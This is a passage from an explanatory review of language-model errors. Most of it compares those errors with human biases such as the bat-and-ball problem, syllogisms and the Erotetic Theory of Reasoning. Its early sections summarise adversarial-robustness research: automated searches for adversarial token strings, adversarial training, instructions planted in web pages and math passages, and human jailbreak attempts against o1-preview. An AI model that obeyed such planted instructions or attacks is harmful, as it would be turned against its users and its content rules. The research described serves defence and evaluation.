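The results fit with those of the Inverse Scaling Prize better than they first appear to. If larger models rely more on what they have learned, they will do better when a prompt contains a falsehood and worse when it deliberately changes a familiar fact or phrase. Whether size seems to help then depends on which kind of question researchers ask.

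### Inputs found by automated search

Automated searches are a harsher test than a fixed set of questions. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues ran such searches on Pythia models and on Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They trained most of the models to sort texts into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. A program then added a short string of tokens to a text and kept trying new strings until the model changed its answer or the search reached its limit. The string didn't change the correct answer. The researchers counted only texts that the model had classified correctly without the string, so that they wouldn't mistake a lack of ability for a lack of robustness.

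Increasing model size alone improved robustness on some tasks but not on others. When Pythia models judged whether film reviews were positive, the search succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. When the task was detecting spam, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no apparent difference when the task was to pick the longer of two words. The Qwen2.5 classifiers also had mixed results.

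Adversarial training helped much more reliably. The defender runs the search, adds the texts it finds to the training data with their correct labels, retrains the model, and repeats the process. On several tasks, five rounds cut the search's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more compute because each training step takes more compute in a larger model.

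The protection from adversarial training carried over only partly to new kinds of input. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models on text with an adversarial string at the end, then tested them with the string in other positions. When the string came 90% of the way through the text, larger models kept most of their protection and smaller ones kept less. When it came at the beginning, models of all sizes lacked reliable protection.

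If attacker and defender both double their compute, the attacker gains an advantage. For example, if doubling the compute for adversarial training means a successful search needs 40% more compute, an attacker who has also doubled their compute has more than enough. Howe and colleagues found this advantage at every model size they studied, but it shrank as models grew. They suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues, but this extrapolates far beyond the models tested, which had at most 12 billion parameters.

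*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports a similar result for inputs meant to get past a model's refusals, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Larger models took more compute to attack, but their robustness didn't necessarily improve to match.

### More time to think

Researchers can isolate the effect of thinking time more easily than the effect of size, because they can run the same model with different amounts of thinking time. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI did this with o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They did not train the models to resist the inputs used in the study.

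In the simplest tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem while ignoring a marked passage that an attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. One method was to fill the passage with solved examples that all had the desired kind of wrong answer. More examples made the attack succeed more often, but for any fixed number of examples, its success rate fell towards zero as the model thought for longer. Instructions planted in a web page also stopped working in most settings once the model had enough time to think.

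The trend wasn't always steady. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the right answer, a little extra thinking initially made the attack more successful. Zaremba and colleagues think the model couldn't carry out the attacker's pattern with very little thinking, so it needed some thinking before it could be misled and more to resist. This resembles U-shaped scaling, with thinking time in place of model size.

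Extra thinking also did little to stop attackers who reworded harmful requests until they seemed harmless. Zaremba and colleagues attributed this to ambiguity in the rules, since even people disagreed about whether some answers broke them. In another test, 40 people who didn't know how long o1-preview was set to think tried to get it to violate its content rules. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest of five settings and 22.6 at the highest. The three middle settings hardly differed, at 15.6 to 16.8, and each average is based on only 20 successful prompts.

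Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that longer thinking could also make smaller, openly available reasoning models more robust. But when the intermediate reasoning steps were accessible, models became less robust the more they reasoned. Longer reasoning gives an attacker more text to exploit, even if the final answer is sound.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) followed the approach of the Inverse Scaling Prize. They built tasks, some with distracting details, on which models become less accurate as they reason for longer. Because they designed the tasks to produce this decline, their results show that it can happen but not that it is common.

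These findings are compatible because longer thinking can both correct wrong answers and spoil right ones. Suppose a model first answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and longer thinking corrects half of its wrong answers but spoils a tenth of its right ones. The model gains 20 right answers and loses 6, for a total of 74. If it had first answered 90 correctly, then at the same rates it would gain 5 and lose 9, and its total would fall to 86. Longer thinking is therefore most useful when the first answer is likely to be the lure, and riskier when it is likely to be right.

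The rates themselves also depend on the task. In Zaremba and colleagues' mathematics tests, the model could tell which passage to ignore, so further checking could only help it do so. They say that a model must have the rules and be able to distinguish the parts of its input before thinking can help it apply those rules. In the kiwi problem from *GSM-Symbolic*, however, nothing marks the five smaller kiwis as irrelevant, so a model that keeps thinking about them has more chances to find a reason to subtract them.

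*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra thinking adds more robustness to models that are already fairly robust, for example because they were trained on similar attacks. It proposes that thinking helps more when the parts of an adversarial input resemble something in the training data. If so, thinking time can't fully substitute for training on difficult inputs.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

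Accuracy doesn't show whether a model makes the same mistake every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models each question at least 30 times in most of their tests and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always gives the same wrong answer and approaches 1 if its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

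For example, if a question has options A to D and A is correct, we can write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. We then measure error as the squared distance from the right answer. This is one of several versions that Hägele and colleagues used, and they found similar patterns with all of them.

| Answers over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
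|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| A 40%, B 60% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| A 40%, B 20%, C 20%, D 20% | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The models in the last two rows are equally accurate, but one is drawn to B and the other errs in every direction.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. Errors were more inconsistent on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Those questions tended to be harder, so the researchers compared different runs on the same question. Longer runs were still considerably more inconsistent than shorter ones, although their accuracy was similar.

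This doesn't prove that thinking longer makes a model inconsistent, since a run may be long because the model has lost track of the problem. When the researchers allowed or requested more reasoning, accuracy improved and inconsistency fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. An unusually long run is therefore a warning sign of inconsistency, but giving a model more time doesn't seem to cause it.

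Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on MMLU questions of every difficulty. On easy questions, the larger models' remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, they were at least as inconsistent as the smaller models' errors, though this trend was noisy. Bias fell faster than variance on these questions, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. This doesn't mean that the larger models made more inconsistent errors in total.

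Wrong answer keys can also distort this measure, because a model that gives the true answer every time will appear consistently wrong.

Consistency matters for the comparison with people because an error that changes from run to run can't match a stable human pattern. If most people who miss the question in the table choose B, the model that spreads its errors across all the wrong answers will agree with them no more often than chance. The repeated questions in Studdiford and Lupyan's study showed that people's mistakes can be much more stable.

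But a model can be inconsistent and still make human-like errors. The model that alternates between A and B has an error-incoherence of 0.40, yet it chooses the human lure every time it is wrong. Researchers therefore need to record both how much a model's answers vary over repeated runs and which wrong answers it gives.

Combining several runs helps to separate bias from variance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers over groups of up to 32 runs, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. Codex also solved many more of the problems with irrelevant sentences when its final answer was the most common of 20. The mistakes that remain after runs are combined are the ones a model makes reliably, and they are the best candidates to compare with people's mistakes.

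## Psychological tests of bias given to language models

Psychologists have spent decades writing questions that people get wrong in predictable ways. Each question has a known tempting wrong answer, and usually a record of how many people chose it. Collections written to fool models mostly lack this information. With it, researchers can check whether a model errs and whether it gives the same wrong answer as people.

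The best-known example is the bat-and-ball problem. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? The answer is 5 cents, because if the ball costs x, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10. The tempting answer of 10 cents comes from subtracting $1.00 from $1.10, which would be right if the bat cost $1.00. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

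In 2005 Shane Frederick combined this problem with two others to make the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). One asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if five machines make five widgets in five minutes. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but each machine makes one widget in five minutes, so the answer is five. The other describes a patch of lily pads that doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and asks when it covers half the lake. The tempting answer is day 24, but the patch doubles daily, so the answer is day 47. The arithmetic is easy, and Frederick wanted to measure whether people resist the first answer that comes to mind. *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024) found that the test predicts people's beliefs, preferences and judgements better than more typical mathematics tests do.

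The Moses illusion comes from the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people answer two, although they know that the Ark was Noah's. In the original 1981 study, 52% of 61 people missed the mistake. Psychologists call such questions semantic illusions.

### Intuitive errors in GPT-3 and ChatGPT

In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave ten OpenAI models 150 new Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) problems, 50 of each of three types, and 50 semantic illusions. In one CRT problem, a colony of bats doubles daily and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is when it half-fills the cave. The researchers counted 59 days as correct, 30 days as intuitive and anything else as atypical. They also recruited 500 people online and excluded 45 who admitted to using a language model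 or other help. Each person answered one CRT problem of each type and one semantic illusion.

The table shows the results on the CRT problems, with the GPT-3 models in order of size. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Respondent | Correct | Intuitive error | Intuitive share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 89% |
| GPT-3 babbage | 15% | Under 5% | Under 6% |
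| GPT-3 curie | 15% | 21% | 25% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 84% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 37% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 0% |

The smallest models mostly gave wrong answers that people would not find tempting, such as GPT-1's "a lot". Nearly all the correct answers from babbage and curie were luck, because these models tended to repeat the most frequent number in the question, which happens to be the right answer to problems like the one about widgets. Larger models could process the questions well enough to give the tempting wrong answer, and davinci-003 gave it more often than people did.

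ChatGPT reversed the trend, and size is unlikely to be the reason. OpenAI says it made ChatGPT-3.5 by training davinci-003 further for conversation, so the two models are probably about the same size.

Results on the semantic illusions were similar. People answered 26% correctly and fell for 64%. davinci-003 answered 18% correctly and fell for 72%, while ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 answered 74% and 88% correctly.

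ChatGPT-4's score of zero in the last column is weak evidence about the kinds of errors it makes, since it made only six mistakes on 150 problems (4%). *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), an earlier draft with slightly different figures, reports that GPT-4 fell for 8% of the semantic illusions, or four questions.

Most of ChatGPT's answers to the Cognitive Reflection Test problems included written reasoning. When Hagendorff and colleagues told the models to give the shortest possible answer without explanation, ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly, but ChatGPT-4's fell from 95% to 88%, and its intuitive errors rose from 0% to 10%. ChatGPT-4 could therefore solve most of the problems without writing out its reasoning, but when it failed, it usually gave the intuitive wrong answer that people tend to give.

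Reasoning affected davinci-003 differently. When the researchers told it to use algebra, it made fewer mistakes, and a smaller share of them were human-like. Its correct answers rose from 5% to 28% and its intuitive errors fell from 80% to 29%, but its atypical errors rose from 15% to 43% because it often set up or carried out the algebra badly.

### Answers and methods from memory

Contamination, where a model has already seen the test problems in training, is a particular worry with problems as famous as those in the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2023), Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 the three original CRT problems word for word, along with other classic tasks. According to *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, GPT-3 tended to fall for the same traps as people on the CRT, even though the solutions were online. On other tasks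 it did as well as people or better. But Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi note in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (2024) that small changes in wording could sharply reduce its performance, and that it had probably seen the tasks in training.

Hagendorff and colleagues wrote new problems to avoid contamination, but a model could still have memorized the method. Every version of the bat-and-ball problem can be solved by subtracting the price difference from the total and halving the result.

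Models can learn such methods quickly. The researchers gave davinci-003 solved examples of the same type before each new problem. Its accuracy rose from 2% to 92% after two examples of the widget type, from 12% to 92% after seven of the lily-pad type, and from 0% to 78% after 30 of the bat-and-ball type. The researchers think ChatGPT's training data probably included enough similar problems for it to answer new ones without working through them.

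Memory is a less likely explanation for the semantic illusions, which vary much more. Giving davinci-003 ten or more solved examples still raised its accuracy on them from 18% to over 64%. The model may have learned from the examples to expect a mistake in the question, since all 50 illusions contain one.

Hagendorff and Fabi also removed the "more than" phrase from the bat-and-ball problems, which made the lure, simple subtraction, correct. Davinci-003 then solved all of them, so it could do the arithmetic, and the phrase must have caused its errors. The same change would be a good test of newer models, because one that had memorized the method might still halve the result, just as models given altered riddles explain tricks that are no longer there.

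People can memorize the answers too. *Has the Standard Cognitive Reflection Test Become a Victim* calls the CRT by far the most popular measure of its kind, and *Upon Repeated Reflection* warns that people who take many online studies may learn its answers by taking the test repeatedly or from each other. Memorization probably made little difference to Hagendorff and colleagues' human results, since their participants got 38% of the new problems right, compared with 41% for the 3,428 people in Frederick's study.

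### Believable conclusions

People also judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion, a well-documented weakness. For example, many people accept that if all students read and some readers write essays, then some students write essays. This doesn't follow, because the readers who write essays might all be non-students. People are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form whose conclusion is that some students are professors.

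Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, tested whether a problem's subject affects how people and models reason by changing the subject while keeping the logic the same. They, too, wrote new problems.

The models included several versions of Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. When judging whether arguments like these were valid, both people and models did better when the logical answer was also the believable one. Both were especially prone to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion was believable. Models also tended to struggle with the same problems as people, even after the researchers controlled for believability. Larger models were generally more accurate but weren't necessarily less affected by what a conclusion was about. Newer Gemini models showed similar effects.

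The effect on accuracy was too small to detect on an easier task, where people and models completed sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…". Nearly everyone can work out that seas must then be smaller than puddles, even though the conclusion sounds odd.

Lampinen and colleagues also used the Wason selection task, in which four cards show D, F, 3 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D has a 3 on the back. The answer is D and 7, because only a D paired with a number other than 3 breaks the rule, but many people choose D and 3. More people answer correctly when the cards stand for customers in a bar and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. In that version, the correct choices are the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

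Models also tended to do better with realistic rules, but their wrong answers differed from people's. Participants had to choose exactly two cards, and people often wrongly picked the two mentioned in the rule, two letters, or two numbers. Models made these mistakes less often and more often paired a card like the F, which can't break the rule, with a number.

The difference in wrong answers is less well established than the shared effect of believable content. It partly depends on how the researchers corrected for some answers being more probable as text than others, and without the correction the models' errors were sometimes closer to people's. The human participants also did no better than chance overall. Only the slowest 15% beat chance, and only with realistic rules, so some of the quicker participants may not have tried hard.

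### Syllogisms and larger models

*A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) looked more closely at which wrong conclusions people and models draw. It used syllogisms, arguments with two premises that link A to B and B to C. There are 64 kinds, depending on the order of the terms and whether each premise says "all", "some", "none" or "some are not". A conclusion about A and C follows from 27 of them, and for the other 37 the right response is "nothing follows".

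The human data came from 139 people who had answered all 64 kinds of syllogism. The researchers compared their answers with those of four sizes of PaLM 2, which had no additional training to match human preferences, and told the models to think step by step. They filled each syllogism with 30 sets of unrelated words, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers, so that beliefs about the subject would not affect the answer. The wording was new, but a model could have learned about the logical forms in training because they are very old.

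On the 27 syllogisms with a valid conclusion, people were right about half the time and the best model about 75% of the time. Larger models were generally more accurate, although the largest did slightly worse than the second largest. The syllogisms that were hard for the models were also hard for people, but the larger models solved several that people usually got wrong.

When people get a syllogism wrong, they usually give a variety of answers, but in a few cases most of them give the same wrong one. Suppose that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists. Most people conclude that no artists are chemists, but an artist could be a chemist without being a baker. Only 3% of the human answers gave the correct conclusion, that some chemists, namely the bakers, are not artists.

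To find such cases, Eisape and colleagues compared the accuracy on each syllogism with the entropy of the answers:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of responses that give each answer, and the sum is over all answers. The entropy H is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and about 2.1 if eight answers are equally common. Accuracy is usually low where entropy is high, because people who don't know the answer disagree. Low accuracy with low entropy on a syllogism is therefore a sign of a shared fallacy.

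The three clearest human fallacies also stood out in the models' answers. Across all 27 syllogisms, larger models departed from the usual relationship in a pattern closer to people's. Accuracy on syllogisms like the artists-and-bakers one fell as model size increased. Larger models can therefore make fewer mistakes overall but be somewhat more prone to particular human fallacies. This evidence comes from only four sizes of one older model family. Llama 2 models, which the researchers tested less thoroughly, failed on some syllogisms that people find easy.

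The models also almost never answered "nothing follows", even for the 37 syllogisms where it was correct. People are reluctant to give this answer too, but much less so. The accuracy figures above leave out those 37 syllogisms. A model that got 75% of the other 27 right and none of the 37 would score only 32% on the full set. The instructions may be partly responsible, since Eisape and colleagues could get models to give this answer by asking in another way.

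### Errors outside the human pattern

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found less human-like errors. They gave seven models 12 classic tasks, ten times each, and counted an error as human-like if it matched the bias the task was designed to reveal. The last column below shows the share of each model's wrong answers that were human-like. Llama 2 70b declined to answer 41.7% of the time.

| Model | Correct | Human-like error | Other error | Human-like share of wrong answers |
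|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.8% | 4.2% | 15.0% | 22% |
| Claude 2 | 65.0% | 12.5% | 21.7% | 37% |
| Bard | 59.2% | 8.3% | 32.5% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 | 33.3% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 33% |
| Llama 2 13b | 24.2% | 3.3% | 70.0% | 5% |
| Llama 2 7b | 21.7% | 16.7% | 60.8% | 22% |
| Llama 2 70b | 20.0% | 0% | 38.3% | 0% |

Most of the errors were faulty logic, bad arithmetic or factual mistakes. Sometimes a model reasoned correctly but gave an answer that didn't match its reasoning. Models also often changed their answers when asked again.

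These shares are far below the 84% for davinci-003 on the CRT, but the two studies used different tasks. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also took the human errors from earlier research instead of testing people. Some people would have made arithmetic mistakes on these tasks too, but the scoring treats such mistakes as unlike human errors, so the shares probably understate how human-like the models' errors were.

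Results also differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In the Linda problem, a description makes Linda sound like a feminist, and people often judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. It can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. GPT-3.5 made the human error in at least six of its ten runs and Claude 2 in at least seven. GPT-4 got the problem wrong four times but never made the human error.

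Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi kept the classic wording of the tasks so that they could compare the results with human studies, but this meant the tasks might have appeared in the models' training data. GPT-4 identified the Monty Hall problem by name in nine of ten runs. In this problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing door, and the contestant should switch to the remaining one. Llama 2 13b gave the right answer every time but supported it with sound reasoning in only four of ten runs, as one would expect if it had memorized the answer.

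They also tried versions that explain the problem more clearly, which makes it easier for people. Models generally did no better on these, except on a problem about the meaning of a positive medical test. The researchers suggest that the classic versions had an advantage because they were more likely to be in the training data.

### Training and thinking time

ChatGPT's results suggest that training a model for conversation can remove human-like errors, but it may also add them. According to Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's summary, *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak and colleagues, 2023) found that instruction tuning and training on human feedback improved models but could also introduce or strengthen three biases. These were belief bias, the tendency to accept believable conclusions; the decoy effect, where adding an inferior option changes which of the others people prefer; and the certainty effect,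 an excessive preference for a sure outcome.

Lampinen and colleagues, by contrast, found that instruction tuning had no consistent effect on how much believable content influenced a model. Flan-PaLM 2, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2, behaved much like the untuned model. The effect of instruction tuning may therefore depend on the model or the training data.

More recent models have moved away from people on several biases, according to Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*. The study used 30 short scenarios about business decisions, five for each of six biases, and sent 12,350 requests to seven models. Each scenario had a plain version and one with a detail that tends to sway people. The bias score is the change in the average answer between them:

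s = k × (μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1)

Here μ_C is the average answer to the plain version, μ_T is the average answer to the other version, and n is the number of points on the answer scale. The factor k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the answers shifted in the same direction as people's do. If an irrelevant number raises the average from 5.0 to 6.6 on an 11-point scale, and would also raise people's answers, the score is 0.16.

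| Bias | What tends to sway people | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | An irrelevant number | +0.163 |
| Availability | Examples that come easily to mind | −0.035 |
| Escalation of commitment | Having already invested in a plan | −0.070 |
| Confirmation | Already holding a belief | −0.139 |
| Framing | Describing outcomes as gains or losses | −0.336 |
| Loss aversion | The prospect of a loss | −0.586 |

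Anchoring was the only bias that Kraishan's tests found in the human direction. It appeared in every model, while framing, loss aversion, confirmation and escalation all ran opposite to the direction expected of people. Because there were only five scenarios per bias, just the anchoring and framing results were statistically reliable. Kraishan took the scenarios from a public benchmark and did not test people on them, so the expected human direction also comes from earlier work.

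A negative score is not always a sign of poor judgement. Kraishan suggests that the loss-aversion result is consistent with simply choosing the option with the best average outcome. If so, the models were responding to a relevant difference between the options, and their answers weren't errors.

Kraishan also tested whether reasoning reduces bias, comparing reasoning models from four families with models that answered directly, or with the same model with its reasoning switched off. The reasoning models' scores were on average 0.031 further from zero, in either direction (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074). This is no evidence that reasoning reduces bias, nor is it good evidence that reasoning increases it.

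Allowing more reasoning did not reliably reduce bias in any model, but the models often used much less than they were allowed. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 used 620 on average and GPT-5.1 used 118. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned for longer, but the limits had little effect on them. The study therefore can't show what much longer reasoning would do. Its models were also smaller or older than the strongest ones available when it appeared in October 2026.

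Kraishan had slightly more success with an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering. It reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but the average reduction was only 0.015, less than a tenth of the original effect, and was not statistically significant.

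## The claim that stronger models make more human-like errors

On several psychological tests, newer models made fewer of the mistakes that people typically make. But researchers at Oxford have argued that models' remaining mistakes look more human as the models improve. *Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, 2023) based this claim on three generations of GPT. *Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) extended it to 38 models from many developers.

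Both studies rely on the Erotetic Theory of Reasoning (ETR), which predicts the conclusions people will draw from a set of premises, including incorrect ones. The philosopher Philipp Koralus, who worked on both studies, had published the first version of the theory with Salvador Mascarenhas a decade earlier.

### How the theory explains a fallacy

Suppose a hand of cards contains at least an ace and a queen, or else at least a king and a jack. It also contains an ace. What, if anything, follows?

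In several studies, most people concluded that the hand contained a queen, but it could contain a king, a jack and an ace without a queen.

"Erotetic" means question-based. According to the theory, people treat the first premise as a question about whether the hand is ace-and-queen or king-and-jack, and the second premise as the answer. An ace fits the first alternative and isn't mentioned in the second, so they drop the second and conclude that the hand contains a queen. This is a mistake because nothing in the premises rules out the king-and-jack hand.

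The theory states this step as a rule. Each alternative is a set of statements, and the reasoner keeps whichever alternatives have the most statements in common with the answer:

overlap = |alternative ∩ answer|

Asking a further question changes the result. Suppose you stop before the second premise and ask whether the king-and-jack hand might also contain an ace. That alternative then splits in two:

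| Alternatives considered | Overlap with "ace" | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the further question** | | |
| Ace, queen | 1 | Yes |
| King, jack | 0 | No |
| **With the further question** | | |
| Ace, queen | 1 | Yes |
| King, jack, ace | 1 | Yes |
| King, jack, no ace | 0 | No |

With the further question, two alternatives survive and only one contains a queen, so the fallacy disappears. The two lists of alternatives are logically equivalent, but they lead to different conclusions. This is central to the theory, which, as HAI Lab's *Overview* explains, treats logically equivalent pieces of information differently if they raise different questions. (HAI Lab is Koralus's research group at Oxford.)

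The same process also produces correct conclusions. Suppose a hand has a king if it has an ace, and it does have an ace. The first premise gives two alternatives, a hand with an ace and a king, and a hand with no ace. The answer "ace" fits only the first, so there must be a king. Further questions don't change this conclusion, because every alternative they add has no ace. The theory calls a conclusion that no further question would change an erotetic equilibrium, and Koralus has proved that such conclusions are logically valid.

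Koralus and his colleagues also apply the theory to probability and decisions. People are more likely to buy a video when the alternative is described as not buying it than when it is described as saving the money for other purchases. According to the theory, the first description doesn't prompt them to ask what else the money could buy.

Since good and bad reasoning come from the same process, the theory implies that a model could learn human fallacies from text that contains mostly correct reasoning, so better models might plausibly commit more of them. But the theory also implies that a reasoner who asks enough questions will avoid these fallacies. If stronger models work through more of these questions before they answer, they should commit fewer fallacies. The theory could therefore fit either a rise or a fall in fallacies, depending on whether models improve by imitating ordinary reasoning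 or by checking it more thoroughly.

### Three generations of GPT

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as they stood in March 2023, on 61 problems from Koralus's book on the theory, including the Linda problem and Wason's card task. Psychologists had already tested many of these problems on people, but for the others there was only the theory's prediction of how people would answer.

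The researchers posed each problem in two ways. In one, they asked the model "What, if anything, follows?" and it had to produce its own conclusion. In the other, they asked whether the conclusion predicted by the theory followed. If that conclusion was wrong and the model accepted it, they counted this as endorsing a fallacy.

| Share of the 61 problems | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
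| Correct answer produced | 56% | 48% | 64% |
| Fallacy produced | 18% | 33% | 34% |
| Correct answer endorsed | 48% | 52% | 72% |
| Fallacy endorsed | 18% | 23% | 20% |
| Fallacy produced or endorsed | 26% | 43% | 36% |

The claim that better models commit more human fallacies depends on the second row. GPT-3 produced the fallacy on 11 problems and GPT-4 on 21, a significant increase (p = 0.0135). GPT-3 endorsed the fallacy on 11 problems, GPT-3.5 on 14 and GPT-4 on 12, with no significant change. If we count a problem when the model either produced or endorsed the fallacy, GPT-3.5 did significantly worse than GPT-3, but GPT-4 did not.

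Even the three significant results would fail a standard correction for multiple tests. Comparing three models on three measures of fallacy takes nine tests, so the correction would require a p-value below about 0.006, and all three were near 0.014.

The procedure may also have favoured the first measure. If a model's answer implied the predicted conclusion without stating it, the researchers asked a follow-up question on the topic. This gave the model another chance to state the fallacy, and models that wrote longer answers would probably get that chance more often. GPT-3 could write only 256 tokens, although the researchers resubmitted questions when its answers were cut off.

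GPT-4 produced significantly more fallacies when asked what follows from some premises than it endorsed when asked whether a specific conclusion follows, so it could sometimes reject a conclusion that it would have offered itself. People's answers also often differ between these two kinds of question. A user may therefore get a better answer by asking a model to check a specific conclusion than by asking it what follows.

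Almost all of the rise in fallacies the models produced came between GPT-3 (davinci-003) and GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT-3.5). Model size probably doesn't explain the rise, because the two models are probably about the same size. On Hagendorff and colleagues' Cognitive Reflection Test problems, human-like errors fell steeply between the same two models, so the direction of the trend evidently depends on the problems.

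The trend is clearer in the share of each model's errors that were fallacies. If every fallacy also counted as an incorrect answer, fallacies made up 11 of GPT-3's 27 errors when it produced its own conclusions, 20 of GPT-3.5's 32, and 21 of GPT-4's 22. For endorsement, the figures were 11 of 32, 14 of 29 and 12 of 17. The share rose on both measures, but for endorsement it rose because other errors fell from 21 with GPT-3 to 5 with GPT-4, while the number of fallacies accepted stayed about the same.

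Koralus and Wang-Maścianica also tested whether asking further questions would remove the fallacies, as the theory predicts. They gave each model problems on which it had committed a fallacy and told it to turn each premise into a question and keep track of the alternatives. For comparison, they gave it the same problems with a plain instruction to reason step by step.

| Fallacies removed | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
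|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instruction | 4 of 8 | 4 of 17 | 8 of 19 |
| Instruction to ask questions | 4 of 8 | 14 of 17 | 7 of 19 |

The instruction helped GPT-3.5 much more than ordinary step-by-step reasoning did, but it gave the other two models no advantage. The result therefore supports the theory's remedy only for GPT-3.5. Some of the fallacies might have disappeared if the researchers had simply asked again, because they had chosen problems the model had just got wrong.

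### Thirty-eight models

Richardson and colleagues replaced the book's examples with 383 new problems generated by a program. The program started with simple arguments from the book and altered them at random, for instance by negating a statement or adding another alternative. It then combined the results into sets of premises and kept a problem only if the theory predicted a single definite conclusion that didn't logically follow.

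The researchers set these problems in 12 fictional or specialist settings, such as alchemy and astronomy, to make it unlikely that a model had seen them in training. Slightly shortened, the premises of one problem are:

- Either moon 2 is not visible, or moon 2 is visible.
- Either asteroid B is visible, or moon 2 is visible.

The first premise is true whatever the moon looks like, so it adds no information. The second can be true even if only the asteroid is visible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nevertheless concluded that moon 2 is visible. The theory predicts this fallacy because the second premise mentions a visible moon, so it overlaps more with the first premise's visible-moon alternative, and the reasoner discards the other.

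For scoring, GPT-4.1-mini first translated each answer into logical notation without seeing the premises. A program then marked the answer correct if it followed from the premises. If it didn't, PyETR, a software version of the theory, checked whether the theory predicted that people would accept it. The fallacy rate is the share of a model's incorrect answers that the theory predicted.

The researchers compared models using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Models with higher ratings tended to have higher fallacy rates, with a rank correlation of 0.360 (p = 0.0265). The models' accuracy, which averaged 40.6% and ranged from 18.6% to 91.7%, was not correlated with their ratings. The proportion of all answers that were fallacies also had no significant relationship with the ratings.

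The title "Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors" could mean either that stronger models' errors are more human-like or that stronger models make human-like errors more often. The data support only the first reading, but the introduction to the June 2025 version claimed that more capable models were "significantly more likely to commit human-like reasoning errors".

The version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, is called *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*. Its abstract makes the narrower claim that fallacies make up a larger share of a stronger model's incorrect answers, and emphasizes the mix of errors more than their rate. Richardson and colleagues also say they draw no causal conclusion. However, the project page, HAI Lab's *Humans In Humans Out*, still has the old title and the claim that models' mistakes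 increasingly resemble human fallacies as the models improve.

### How strong the trend is

The linear correlation between rating and fallacy rate was statistically significant but weak, at 0.364. Squaring this gives about 0.13, so differences in rating account for about 13% of the variation in fallacy rates. The rest comes from differences between models that the rating doesn't capture, or from noise. With only 38 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.05 to 0.61, so the true relationship could be anything from almost nonexistent to fairly strong.

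Even this interval is calculated as if the models were independent, but 22 of the 38 came from three developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral), and several were successive versions of the same model. Models that share training data and methods are likely to make similar errors, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

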